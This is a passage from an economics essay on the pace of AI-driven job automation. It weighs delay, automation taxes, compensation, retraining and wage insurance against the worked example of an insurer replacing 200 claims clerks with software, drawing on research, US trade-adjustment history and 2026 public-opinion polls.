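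Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) argued in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* that even without the lump-sum transfers the theorem requires, governments should redistribute through income tax rather than through legal rules such as employment law. Suppose income tax takes 30 cents of each extra dollar people earn, and a legal rule designed to favour the poor takes another cent. People then decide how hard to work as if the tax were 31 percent. If the rule also wastes resources, the government can scrap it and raise the tax to 31 percent. This redistributes the same amount and leaves the incentive to work unchanged, but avoids the waste. The government can then share out the savings and make everybody better off.

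By this reasoning, holding back software to help low-paid clerks is a mistake, because it discourages effort as much as a tax that funded the same help would and also makes insurance more expensive.

The argument covers redistribution according to income, but the clerks' claim may rest on what they lost. Suppose one woman earns $30,000 after losing a $40,000 job to software, and another has always earned $30,000. An income tax and Rawls's difference principle both treat them alike. By James's reasoning, the first woman has an extra claim for what she lost. To pay such claims, a government needs to know who lost what and why.

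Kaplow and Shavell's argument also says nothing about whether a government that scraps the rule will in fact raise the tax.

### The clerks with a five-year delay

Suppose the law makes the insurer wait five years, and future dollars are discounted at 4 percent a year. The software still lasts six years once installed, so customers get the same $60m five years later, which is worth $49.3m today. The delay also reduces each clerk's loss from $200,000 to about $164,000 in today's money. Suppose a little preparation lowers it to $160,000, or $32m for all the clerks.

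| Policy | Customers' total gain | Loss per clerk | Net gain in money | Total on the logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install now, pay nothing | $60m | $200,000 | $20m | −42 |
| Install after five years, pay nothing | $49.3m | $160,000 | $17.3m | −28 |
| Install now, compensate in full | $20m | $0 | $20m | +20 |
| Never install | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The delay wastes $2.7m but still improves the logarithmic total, which gives more weight to a dollar the clerks lose than to a dollar customers gain. Full compensation does much better than either the delay or immediate change without compensation. Once customers have agreed to compensate the clerks in full, adding a five-year delay lowers the total from 20 to about 17.

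The case for delay therefore depends on compensation falling far short. A charge of $7 per customer would give each clerk $35,000, a little over a sixth of her loss, and bring the total to about −27. If the government instead paid 47 of the 200 clerks in full and the other 153 nothing, the result would be grossly unfair but would score about as well as the delay.

The example assumes that customers still get all six years of savings after a delay, which should make supporters of delay cautious. If better software would have replaced this version after six years anyway, the delay eliminates five of those years of savings instead of postponing them. Customers then gain only about $8m, and the total falls to −69, worse than installing at once.

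The other is that never installing the software scores 0, better than −28, so anyone who favours delay on these figures needs a reason to install it at all. The best reason is that the clerks will use the time to prepare, since otherwise a delay only postpones the damage. If five years' warning let them find and train for other work, so that the average loss fell below about $109,000, the software would do more good than harm even without compensation.

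### Taxing automation during the transition

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) work out how gradual a transition should be when the government can't pay the losers directly. In their model, each kind of job is an island. New technology can do the work on some of the islands, and it gets cheaper over time. Employers there won't pay people more than the technology costs, so if software does a clerk's work for $30,000, clerks earn $30,000. A 10 percent tax on the software raises both its cost and clerks' pay to $33,000, and the government divides the revenue equally among all households. Workers leave the affected islands at a steady rate as they find openings or learn new skills. In the long run everyone earns more than before the technology arrived, but people who are slow to leave may wait a long time for those higher earnings.

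The best tax at any moment is a sum over groups of workers. For each group, the formula multiplies three quantities:

(the group's total pay ÷ spending on the technology) × (how much more a dollar is worth to the group than to the average person) × (the percentage by which its pay falls when use of the technology rises by 1 percent)

Suppose the workers still on the affected islands earn twice as much in total as firms spend on the technology. A dollar is worth 20 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and each 1 percent rise in the technology's use lowers their pay by 0.2 percent. Their part of the tax is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percent. Workers elsewhere, who gain from the technology and value a dollar slightly less, add about one percentage point. Years later, half of the affected workers have left and firms spend twice as much on the technology. The ratio of the remaining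 workers' earnings to technology spending is now 0.5, so even if nothing else has changed, their part of the tax falls to 2 percent, and it reaches zero when everyone has left.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine clerical, sales, factory and transport jobs in the United States. Americans who held such jobs in 1985 had 16 percent slower wage growth by 2007 than similar workers in other jobs. The model reproduces a loss this persistent only if workers moved to unaffected jobs slowly, at about 2.7 percent a year. Even with younger workers replacing another 2 percent each year, half of the original group takes nearly 15 years to leave.

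With people moving so slowly, the best tax on automation is 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995. It then declines, reaching 1 percent by 2020 in the scenario with the fastest phase-out. Without the tax, automation makes workers in the affected jobs 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lifetimes and everyone else 8 percent better off. The tax makes the affected workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

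If workers can save, the best policy in the model is close to the insurer's delay. It keeps the technology out almost entirely for the first four or five years, so that people can build up savings and move before their pay falls. Delay costs little in the model because the technology is new and saves little at first. The insurer's software already does $40,000 of work for $15,000, so delaying it is much more expensive. A 10 percent tax would hardly slow its adoption, since it would add only $1,500 to the price. Taxes of this size can smooth the transition to a technology that improves gradually, but they do little to protect workers from one that arrives at less than half their cost.

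### Taxing a technology and holding it back

A small tax on automation and slightly slower technical progress both keep up the pay of affected workers, but the tax costs society much less. Suppose the government adds $1,000 to the price of the $15,000 software. Only firms that would have saved less than $1,000 per job decide not to buy it, so the country loses little output. The other firms pay the $1,000, which the government can give back to households. Now suppose the software costs $16,000 because engineers haven't yet found a cheaper way to make it. The same firms don't buy it, but every firm that does uses up an extra $1,000 of resources, and there is no revenue to give back.

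Lehr and Restrepo estimate that even with no tax in place, average welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower if routine automation had advanced at half the speed for purely technical reasons. In their model, faster technical progress always raises welfare once a government has set the best tax. Their results therefore support taxing the use of claims software for a while, but they do not support obstructing research into it.

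The study found that similar taxes would be best in two cases of trade. Chinese competition displaced workers in a part of the US economy that employed about 1.6 percent of the workforce, and made them 9.5 to 12 percent worse off. Each year, 1.8 percent of them moved to other work. The best tariff on Chinese imports is 5 to 10 percent in the 1990s and falls to 1 percent by 2005 in the fastest scenario. With this tariff, the affected workers would still have lost just under 9 percent, so gradualism would have helped them but left most of their loss uncompensated.

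Colombia did the opposite in 1990, cutting average effective tariffs by 45 percentage points in two years. Workers moved out of the protected industries at a rate of about 3 percent a year. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that, at that rate, tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years later. The speed of the reform would have been justified only if workers had moved at 20 percent a year. But the government had planned a gradual reform and abandoned it for reasons the model leaves out, including the risk that opponents would block it halfway.

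The results depend on other assumptions too. A tax that supports clerks' pay gives them less reason to leave clerical work, which was Hayek's complaint about protecting incomes. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the best tax still starts above zero but falls faster, and in some versions it becomes a subsidy for automation by 2020, which rewards people who moved. They also assume that a dollar of welfare counts equally whoever receives it, and that nothing else is holding the technology back. If firms adopt software too slowly because they can't profit from what other firms learn from them, the government would have to weigh the tax against a subsidy for adoption.

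Economists who favour taxing robots to reduce inequality disagree about how long the tax should last. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, address lasting inequality between people with different abilities, so their tax can be permanent. They estimate it at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value in the United States. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that the tax should end once today's routine workers have retired, because younger people can choose other careers. The temporary tax is a better fit for clerks who chose their trade before the software existed. Models of excessive automation differ from both papers because they justify a tax on efficiency grounds alone.

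Lehr and Restrepo agree with Kaplow and Shavell that if a government could pay people according to the job they had lost, the best tax on technology would be zero at all times. But they think it usually can't, because officials find it hard to tell who lost work to technology and who lost it for ordinary reasons. Broad benefits reach many people whom technology hasn't harmed and weaken everyone's incentive to work. In the model, these drawbacks are large enough that the best response to routine automation raises the general tax rate that pays for the benefits by only about one percentage point.

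### Finding the people who lost

The United States tried for sixty years to compensate workers who lost jobs to imports, and the results show how compensation can fall short. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes the history of the federal programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance. President Kennedy proposed it alongside lower tariffs, and Congress created it in 1962. Together with ordinary unemployment insurance, it could pay up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training.

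To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years they filed 26 applications, and officials rejected every one. Congress loosened the test in 1974. Officials approved 81 percent of applications in 1980 but less than 15 percent in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. The causes of job loss can't have changed that much in a year. Even within one industry, some investigators were much more likely than others to approve a claim.

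Deciding who lost a job to AI would be harder still. Imports have customs records, but an insurer that installs software during a recession may not know how many of its layoffs it would have made anyway. A graduate it would otherwise have hired has no lost job to report. Knowing which occupations AI can affect is not enough either. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million US workers most exposed to AI are in jobs whose holders are, on average, well placed to change jobs. A payment to everyone in an exposed occupation would mostly go to people who could manage without it.

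Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, concludes that officials spent too much effort screening out ineligible workers. It would make most help available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with a supplement for those who face unusual difficulties, and would presume that people in high-risk occupations qualify. This would deliver help faster but target it somewhat less precisely. It is also fairer in one respect, because a low-paid worker whose shop closes would otherwise get less than a well-paid analyst who loses a job to AI.

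Lehr and Restrepo's worry about broad benefits then applies again, but the problem may be smaller than their model implies. *Resilient by Design*, a proposal for two tiers of support, argues that generous benefits generally discourage work only to a limited extent, and that this matters less if AI makes jobs scarce across the economy. A tax on automation also requires information, because officials must know which technology replaces workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's most cautious scenario, the best tax for 1996 is 4.5 percent on technology that replaces clerks and 6.1 percent on technology that replaces factory workers. To set such rates today, an official would have to decide whether a given piece of claims software replaces clerks or helps them, and the same program can do both.

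One advantage of the tax is that it works through pay, so it reaches every clerk still in the trade without anyone having to fill in a form, but it doesn't help clerks who have already lost their jobs.

### Promises that governments don't keep

Trade Adjustment Assistance also shows that compensation can come later than the change it was meant to balance, and can then be cut or ended. Tariffs came down in the 1960s while the programme approved nobody, and by the 1970s unions were calling it "burial insurance". It grew in the 1970s, shrank in 1981, expanded to cover service workers in 2009, and stopped taking new applicants in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

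The programme was small even when it worked. By one estimate that Equitable Growth cites, imports from China cost the United States as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Covering 2 million people at 130,000 a year would have taken about 15 years. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of income that workers lost to trade, payments from the programme rose by less than one cent and all government transfers together rose by about 10 cents.

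If each clerk gets back those 10 cents on the dollar, or $20,000 of her $200,000 loss, at a cost of $4 per customer, the total is about −33, which is worse than the −28 from an uncompensated delay. Delaying the software and then paying a tenth of the smaller loss would bring the total to −22. Given what Americans actually received, there is a reasonable case for gradualism, although a benefits system that paid a fifth of the loss would do better.

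Existing unemployment insurance also has gaps. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that workers must have earned enough over a long enough period, generally 12 months, and be actively looking for work, and that many who qualify never claim. Bruenig is right that governments know how to support people without work, but it is much less certain whether they will support a particular group of clerks at the right time and for long enough.

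A delay benefits clerks before the software arrives, because they keep earning wages, whereas compensation comes afterwards, when customers already have their savings and the clerks have little bargaining power left. A government could deal with this by making customers pay first. If the insurer had to put $40m into a fund before switching on the software, the clerks would not need to trust a future legislature to compensate them.

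Compensation also seems to affect how people vote and what they ask of government. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where officials had rejected a larger share of workers' applications for assistance. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that requests for tariffs were later less likely in counties where more applications had been approved, while rejected applications had no such effect. These are correlations between places, and places with many approvals may differ in other ways. But they fit the idea that people ask governments to stop a change when they don't expect help adjusting to it.

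### Whether the help works

Compensation can reach displaced workers and still fail to restore their working lives. For decades, most evaluations found that Trade Adjustment Assistance did little for participants. The best known, published by the research firm Mathematica in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not joined. Participants earned less while they were training. After four years their earnings had almost caught up, but their total income was still lower, even counting the benefits. Mathematica put the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any gain from freer trade.

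Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, take a similar view of past safety nets in general and warn that expanding them could leave millions of people idle. They use this to argue against new programmes, but if they are right, it also weakens the usual case for letting automation proceed, which is that governments can look after the people who lose out.

The Mathematica researchers acknowledged that people who enter a retraining programme may differ from those who don't in ways that no survey records, perhaps because they have worse prospects without it. The study's four years, which included the Great Recession, may also have been too short and too unusual a period to judge by. The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) addressed the first problem by using differences between the investigators who handled applications. Workers assigned to a lenient investigator were more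 likely to get help, for reasons that had nothing to do with the workers themselves. He found from 20 years of census data that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, despite giving up roughly $10,000 while they trained. The gains faded only in states where training was short.

Hyman's result is stronger evidence than Mathematica's of what the training itself achieved, though it applies to borderline cases, where two investigators might disagree. If retraining did as much for the insurer's clerks, it would cut each loss from $200,000 to $150,000. At a cost of $5 per customer, the total would be about −16, much better than the delay. This assumes there are jobs to train for, but *Adjusting to Automation* reports that only 37 percent of the people the trade programme trained found work in the occupation they had trained for.

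Wage insurance pays people who accept a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards them for going back to work, which addresses Solon and Gramm's concern about idleness. In *Wage insurance*, Litan (2016) presented it as a policy that both American parties could support.

From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered up to $10,000 of wage insurance to workers over 50. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above the age limit with people just below it, who were otherwise much alike. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference then faded. They earned $18,000 more in total over four years. The government received more in extra revenue than it spent on the insurance.

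That is an impressive return, but the insurance covers only a small part of what a displaced clerk loses. A clerk who goes from $40,000 to $30,000 loses $10,000 a year. If the insurance covers half of that for two years, she receives $10,000 against a lifetime loss of $200,000. The insurance might also do less in a mass layoff. When 200 clerks apply for the same few openings, a payment that makes one of them accept a job sooner may only leave another waiting longer.

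### Losses that money can't repay

Money may not be able to replace some of what the clerks lose, such as the value of the work itself. This looks like the best reason to prefer delay, since a clerk who keeps her job keeps everything that goes with it. But a five-year delay protects her from the loss only if she leaves the job for another reason within that time. A clerk of 60 can work until she retires, while a clerk of 40 still loses the work at 45, when it may be harder to start again.

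An insurer could build on this by letting the workforce shrink as people leave. If 8 percent of clerks quit or retire each year and nobody replaces them, about a third will be gone after five years without any layoffs. This spares the people with most to lose, but it closes the trade to newcomers, who may never learn that a job would have existed for them. The shortfall in employment among young Americans in work exposed to AI may partly reflect firms not replacing workers who leave.

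Slowing the change also gives towns time, which money doesn't easily replace, because a new employer may take years to arrive. The United States has a poor record of paying towns instead. A programme for places that lost jobs under the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45m in total and took more than three years to start distributing it. Its failure shows only that Congress didn't try very hard. A larger fund with officials already in place could be more useful to a town than a few more years of claims-processing work.

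### Brakes, buffers and insurance in 2026

Proposals for dealing with AI's effect on jobs multiplied in 2026, and Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts them into four groups.

| Strategy | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI in general | Illinois laws against using AI in place of community college teachers or mental health professionals |
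| Steers | Influence the choices of employers and workers | New York bills to tax companies that replace people, or deny them subsidies |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | New Jersey bills for a right to retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth from AI | A shorter working week, public wealth funds |

The laws that states have passed so far to slow the change don't fit the argument about pace well. Brookings acknowledges that some of them aim to protect consumers as much as workers. A rule that a human must teach a class or make the final decision on a health insurance claim may be a good one, but it has no end date and doesn't give workers time to move to other work. Such rules also cover few of the workers most at risk. Illinois, for example, has one for college teachers but not for claims clerks. Fewer than 6 percent of private-sector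 workers belong to a union, and Brookings researchers found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to belong to one.

Brookings argues for using all four strategies together, since nobody knows how disruption will unfold and relying on a single remedy has failed before. Preparing all four is sensible, but a government must still choose how much to use each at any given time, because compensating workers and slowing automation are partial substitutes. In the clerks' example, a delay helps when people recover a tenth of their losses but does harm when they recover everything. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, even the existing US safety net makes the best tax on automation lower and shorter. A government that improves compensation should therefore do less to slow automation. Legislators could write that into law by tying the length of a delay or the rate of a tax to how much of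 their income displaced workers actually recover.

Anthropic, the AI company, proposed a sequence of this kind in June 2026. The company would start with milder measures and support regulating the pace of displacement only if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. It adds that the rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. If the insurer keeps its clerks while rivals install the software, customers will leave for cheaper policies and the clerks will lose their jobs anyway.

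Training is the most popular of the buffers. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption. But Brookings argues that training doesn't create good jobs by itself, and reports that the United States spends little on it by international standards and gets a poor return.

Insurance is the more promising alternative to delay, because it can pay people without proof of why they lost their jobs. Litan argues in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* that the government can afford a programme to protect workers from disruption by AI. An older Brookings proposal, *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, would have covered half of displaced workers' lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years, once they had found a new job at lower pay. It put the cost at about $3.5bn a year, or $25 per worker.

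For the clerk who now earns $30,000, that policy would pay $5,000 a year. Two years of payments would leave her worse off than a five-year delay, but seven years would give her $35,000 and leave her slightly better off. If costs rose in proportion, the premium would be about $88 per worker a year, and more if AI displaced more people than the estimate assumed or if wages have risen since it was made. Most countries could afford that. Sustaining the policy would be harder, because Congress would have to keep paying for seven years after the software was installed, and it let the last programme of this kind expire.

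## Whether governments serve these values in practice

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse after sixty years, and many critics would expect a law helping the insurer's clerks to fare no better. *Government failure* occurs when public action leaves matters worse than the market alone would have. It can happen because officials lack information, organised groups turn a policy to their own advantage, or the burdens fall on people who have no say. If these failures are common and serious, even a good reason may not justify intervening.

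### What officials can't know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that economists overlook everyday knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A manager may know which machine stands idle on Thursdays, and a claims clerk may know which local builder overcharges. Nobody can pass all of this on to a ministry. Statistics don't solve the problem, because compiling them means lumping together things whose differences matter for the decision.

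Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and users economise on tin without needing to know why it is scarce. Hayek added that economic problems arise only when something changes. A ministry that could run a stable industry tolerably well would therefore struggle most in a labour transition.

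An official could easily make the wrong decision about the insurer. On Levy Yeyati's figures, the insurer should install the software at once if that saves $25,000 a year per clerk, but wait five years if it saves only $20,000. An official who guessed $20,000 when the true saving was $25,000 would order a delay that does more harm than good. The insurer knows the true figure but has a reason to exaggerate it.

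A charge would avoid part of this problem. Suppose the official charges insurers $79,000 for each clerk they lay off now instead of in five years. That is the value of the wait to the clerk and to other people who are retraining. An insurer that saves $25,000 a year would pay the charge and install the software, while one that saves $20,000 would wait. The people who know most about each decision would then make it, as Hayek wanted. But the official still has to set the charge correctly, and the right amount depends on how many people the country can retrain in a year, which nobody has measured.

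The market doesn't have that information either. The price of an insurance policy reflects what customers will pay and the insurer's costs, but not the queue for retraining or the town's half-empty school. So Hayek's argument is strong against letting officials decide firm by firm who may automate, but much weaker against a general rule. A rule requiring a year's notice of layoffs even spreads knowledge, since the insurer knows about them long before the clerks and the local college do.

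### The choices customers have already made

Boudreaux thinks the public has already decided how fast technology should spread. In the letter the John Locke Foundation published, he argues that labour-saving machines are profitable only because customers choose lower prices and workers choose better-paid jobs. When rival employers offer higher wages and workers accept them, labour becomes expensive and machines become worth buying.

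The point about wages fits the history of farming quite well, since many labourers left the land for better pay in towns. It doesn't fit the clerks, because nobody bid up their wages and the insurer wants the software because it costs $15,000.

Customers choose the cheaper policy for its price and may not know about the layoffs. No single customer could prevent the layoffs by paying more. Customers may still vote to prevent them, since, as Buchanan pointed out, people can sensibly buy one thing and vote for another. Attitudes to AI show a similar split. In a survey of 2,000 people for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, 43 percent of the British public agreed that they would use AI in the future, and 48 percent agreed that they would rather avoid technologies based on it.

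Purchases are therefore poor evidence of how fast people want a whole trade to disappear. But Boudreaux is right that limiting the software takes something from customers. A family that would have saved $60 pays for the clerks' security whether it wants to or not, and that counts against the limit, especially if the family is poor.

### Lobbies and uninformed voters

*Public choice* studies politics on the assumption that voters, officials and politicians pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. One of its best-known ideas, from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have only a little.

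Suppose legislators consider a permanent ban on claims software that would cost each of the million customers $60 and save each of the 200 clerks $200,000. If every clerk gives $1,000 to a campaign for the ban, the campaign has $200,000 to spend on protecting $40m. That spending is a good investment for the clerks if it raises the chance of a ban by more than half a percentage point. Hardly any customer would spend an afternoon opposing the ban to save $60. The clerks might well persuade a legislative committee to support the ban, even though they would lose a referendum by a million votes to 200.

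Companies are often better organised than workers. An insurer whose old computers can't run the software would gain from a delay that holds back its rivals, and it would probably cite the clerks' jobs when lobbying for one. Boudreaux has this kind of lobbying in mind when he warns that "crony capitalists" will hijack democratic control. Hayek was equally suspicious of letting organised industries do the planning, which he regarded as monopoly.

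Voters may not notice whether policies serve these values. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most people have little reason to study policy because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Duval and colleagues (2023) examined opinions on employment protection, the rules that make it harder or more expensive to dismiss people. Beliefs explained at least two to three times as much of the variation in these opinions as personal circumstances did. One of the most important factors was how well people understood what such rules do in practice. Almost two-thirds of those who favoured strict protection gave social reasons, such as the fear that deregulation would increase inequality.

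This supports Sagoff's view that people vote as citizens, but it is less encouraging about the quality of their decisions, since someone who supports a law out of concern for others can still be wrong about what it does.

Public choice is a weaker argument against intervention than its admirers sometimes suppose, because the people who gain from automation lobby too. The software company in the example earns $6m a year from the insurer, or $36m over six years. This is nearly as much as the clerks stand to lose, and the company doesn't have to persuade 200 people to contribute. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed changes in US policy and found that the views of affluent people and business groups had a substantial influence on the outcome, while those of average citizens had almost none. Other researchers re-examined the same data and found that rich and middle-income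 Americans agreed on about nine-tenths of the proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the remaining disputes. The size of the bias towards the rich is therefore uncertain.

Lobbyists influence the rules of markets as well as legislatures, so a fair comparison of the two must account for lobbying in both. The risk of capture is greatest when a policy gives particular firms exemptions, permits or subsidies, because each is worth lobbying for. There is much less to gain from lobbying over a benefit that every displaced worker receives on the same terms.

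### What voters ask for

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested how the cause of a layoff affects what people want done about it. In 2018 they showed Americans an invented news story about a garment plant about to close, with 900 jobs at risk. They randomly varied the reason for the closure, and a control group read a version without job losses. Everyone then chose one of three federal responses: doing nothing, giving financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restricting imports. The analysis covers 5,685 people.

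| Reason for the closure | Share who chose to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 10% |
| Bad management | 12% |
| New technology | 16% |
| Falling demand | 17% |
| Production moving to France | 25% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 31% |

In the control group, 68 percent chose financial help. Reading about a closure made people much less willing to do nothing, but on average they switched to import restrictions rather than financial help. This is odd when technology caused the closure, since a tariff doesn't stop machines within the country from doing the work. Some people may have wanted to help garment workers in any way they could. The experiment didn't let participants choose to slow or tax the technology, so we don't know how many would have done so.

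People also cared about who was to blame. Bad management was the only cause that clearly increased support for financial help, and it hardly affected support for import limits, perhaps because those would have rewarded the managers too. Many voters seem to think the government should respond differently to two clerks with the same bills to pay if one lost her job to software and the other to bad management.

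Less reassuringly, a short story easily changed people's answers. Clinton supporters who read about a closure caused by trade were as protectionist as Trump supporters in the control group. Politicians can presumably have a similar effect by choosing which layoffs to talk about. Opinions on AI may be harder to change. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which news about technology's effects on jobs changed support for regulation only modestly on average.

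In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll that October, the figures were 64 and 8 percent. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in that poll thought it highly important for the government to protect the country's workforce, compared with about half for promoting innovation. But people can think AI is moving too fast because they fear losing control of it, so the answers about pace don't amount to support for slower layoffs.

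Few recent polls directly cover limits on automation. In a 2017 Pew poll, Americans preferred, by 58 to 41 percent, a limit on the number of jobs that businesses can replace with machines to the view that businesses are justified in automating if machines do better work at lower cost, according to The Robot Report. Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017) reports that 60 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats supported a limit. In the King's College survey of April 2026, 53 percent of the British public favoured a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, and the same share favoured retraining programmes (Euronews (2026)). The tax would pay for retraining, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

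Poll results on government action depend heavily on the form of the question. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by a group that campaigns for regulation, cites an Ipsos poll in which almost 75 percent of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gave 1,000 people a list of policies and let them choose as many as they liked. Forty percent chose a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to everyone, 37 percent chose free retraining, and 36 percent chose easier access to unemployment benefits. Only 18 percent chose a ban on AI, and 9 percent wanted the government to do nothing.

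*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports the most informative survey, which asked 24,493 people in 11 countries to judge different outcomes of AI at work before the debates of 2026. Support for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs without raising firms' profits, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum. Respondents were weighing gains against losses, contrary to the stereotype of the ignorant voter.

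None of these results shows how much people would give up. Asking customers whether they would pay $40 to compensate the clerks, or lose $60 to keep the software out, would tell us more about premise 4 than asking whether AI is moving too fast. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found this doubt in every age group and at every level of education.

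### How a majority of workers might vote

Economists have also worked out what policies workers would choose if they understood the consequences and voted purely in their own interest. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, model a country where workers are the majority. Workers live on wages and government payments, while entrepreneurs own all the capital, including the machines. Because workers always win the vote, policy gives no weight to entrepreneurs' welfare.

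In the long run, these workers tax capital more heavily than labour and pay themselves the difference as a partial basic income. During automation, however, they vote to lower the tax on capital and accept smaller payments for a while. Entrepreneurs then build up capital faster, which later raises both wages and payments.

Compared with leaving taxes unchanged, the policy makes workers better off by the equivalent of a 0.7 percent rise in consumption, or $350 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Entrepreneurs gain 21.6 percent. Workers gain far less because they give up payments now for higher wages later, and the two nearly cancel out. Entrepreneurs benefit from the lower tax immediately and give up nothing. Workers in the model also don't benefit from a special tax on robots.

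So majority rule need not hold technology back, even when the majority is entirely selfish. But the model assumes that workers can move freely between tasks, so it leaves out the clerks' main problem. It also treats all workers alike, so it can't represent a majority of workers sacrificing a minority. Atolia and colleagues found that workers would cut capital taxes, but about half of the British public wants to tax firms that replace people. Voters may have overlooked the effect on future wages, or they may care about the people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

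### People whom protection leaves out

A law that protects people who already have jobs can make life harder for people who want one. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, dismissing a permanent employee in Spain was expensive, so firms put about a third of their workers on temporary contracts and let many of them go when the slump came. Samuel Bentolila, Pierre Cahuc, Juan Dolado and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2012) compared Spain with France, where the gap in protection between the two kinds of contract was smaller. They estimated that Spain could have avoided about 45 percent of the rise in unemployment if it had adopted French rules beforehand. The estimate comes from a model, but it suggests that protecting some workers can greatly increase the risk of unemployment for others.

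The insurer might respond to a ban on layoffs in the same way, by hiring no more trainees. A 22-year-old who would have become a clerk would then lose that chance so that current clerks could keep their jobs. The AP-NORC poll found more concern about the pace of AI among adults under 30 than among those over 60. The younger adults may fear that AI will remove the jobs they hope to get, and a rule that protects only current employees would not prevent that.

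People abroad can't vote in American elections. When Di Tella and Rodrik changed the country in their story from France to Cambodia, support for import limits rose by six percentage points, although Cambodian garment workers are far poorer than French ones. Respondents may have been thinking of child labour or unsafe factories, but telling them about such abuses made no difference overall. Markets do better than elections on this point because they let foreign workers sell their labour to American customers.

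The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, published *Why America Must Embrace Job-Killing Technology* in 2025. The paper bluntly objects that debates about AI treat workers' interests as the public interest, when children, students, consumers and retired people also have something at stake. It argues that all customers benefit when automation lowers prices or improves products, while only some workers are hurt.

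That is a fair challenge to anyone who counts only the clerks. ITIF's ethical argument is weaker. ITIF claims that no automation could take place in a world that followed Rawls, because somebody always loses. But Rawls's difference principle does not forbid every change that leaves somebody worse off, and it might well allow the insurer's software. The rule that nobody may lose is the test for a Pareto improvement, which comes from economics, not Rawls.

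ITIF would be delighted to see half of American jobs automated in a decade or so, and expects living standards to double as a result. Half the workforce could then produce what everyone produces now. But living standards would double only if the other half found new work and were twice as productive in it as before. If they produced only as much as they used to, output would rise by 50 percent, and if they found no work, it wouldn't rise at all. The doubling therefore depends on displaced workers moving into new jobs, the transition that worries ITIF's opponents.

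ITIF's essay also accepts more of the case for intervention than its title suggests. In a postscript, ITIF argues that the American system for helping displaced workers needs serious improvement. It leaves "society as a whole" to decide which innovations to use and how, and criticises only the idea that engineers should decide. ITIF and the supporters of gradualism therefore disagree mainly about what works.

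### Countries that slow down alone

ITIF also argues that the United States can't risk holding back while it competes with China. It allows that Americans might "indulge in comfort" in 50 or 100 years. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development for a similar reason, according to Fortune.

The argument is strong for goods that countries trade. If one country delays the use of robots in its car factories, its cars cost more and buyers choose foreign ones. The workers then lose their jobs to imports instead of robots, and the country loses the factory too. Paying displaced workers from general taxes is safer in such industries because it doesn't raise the cost of each car.

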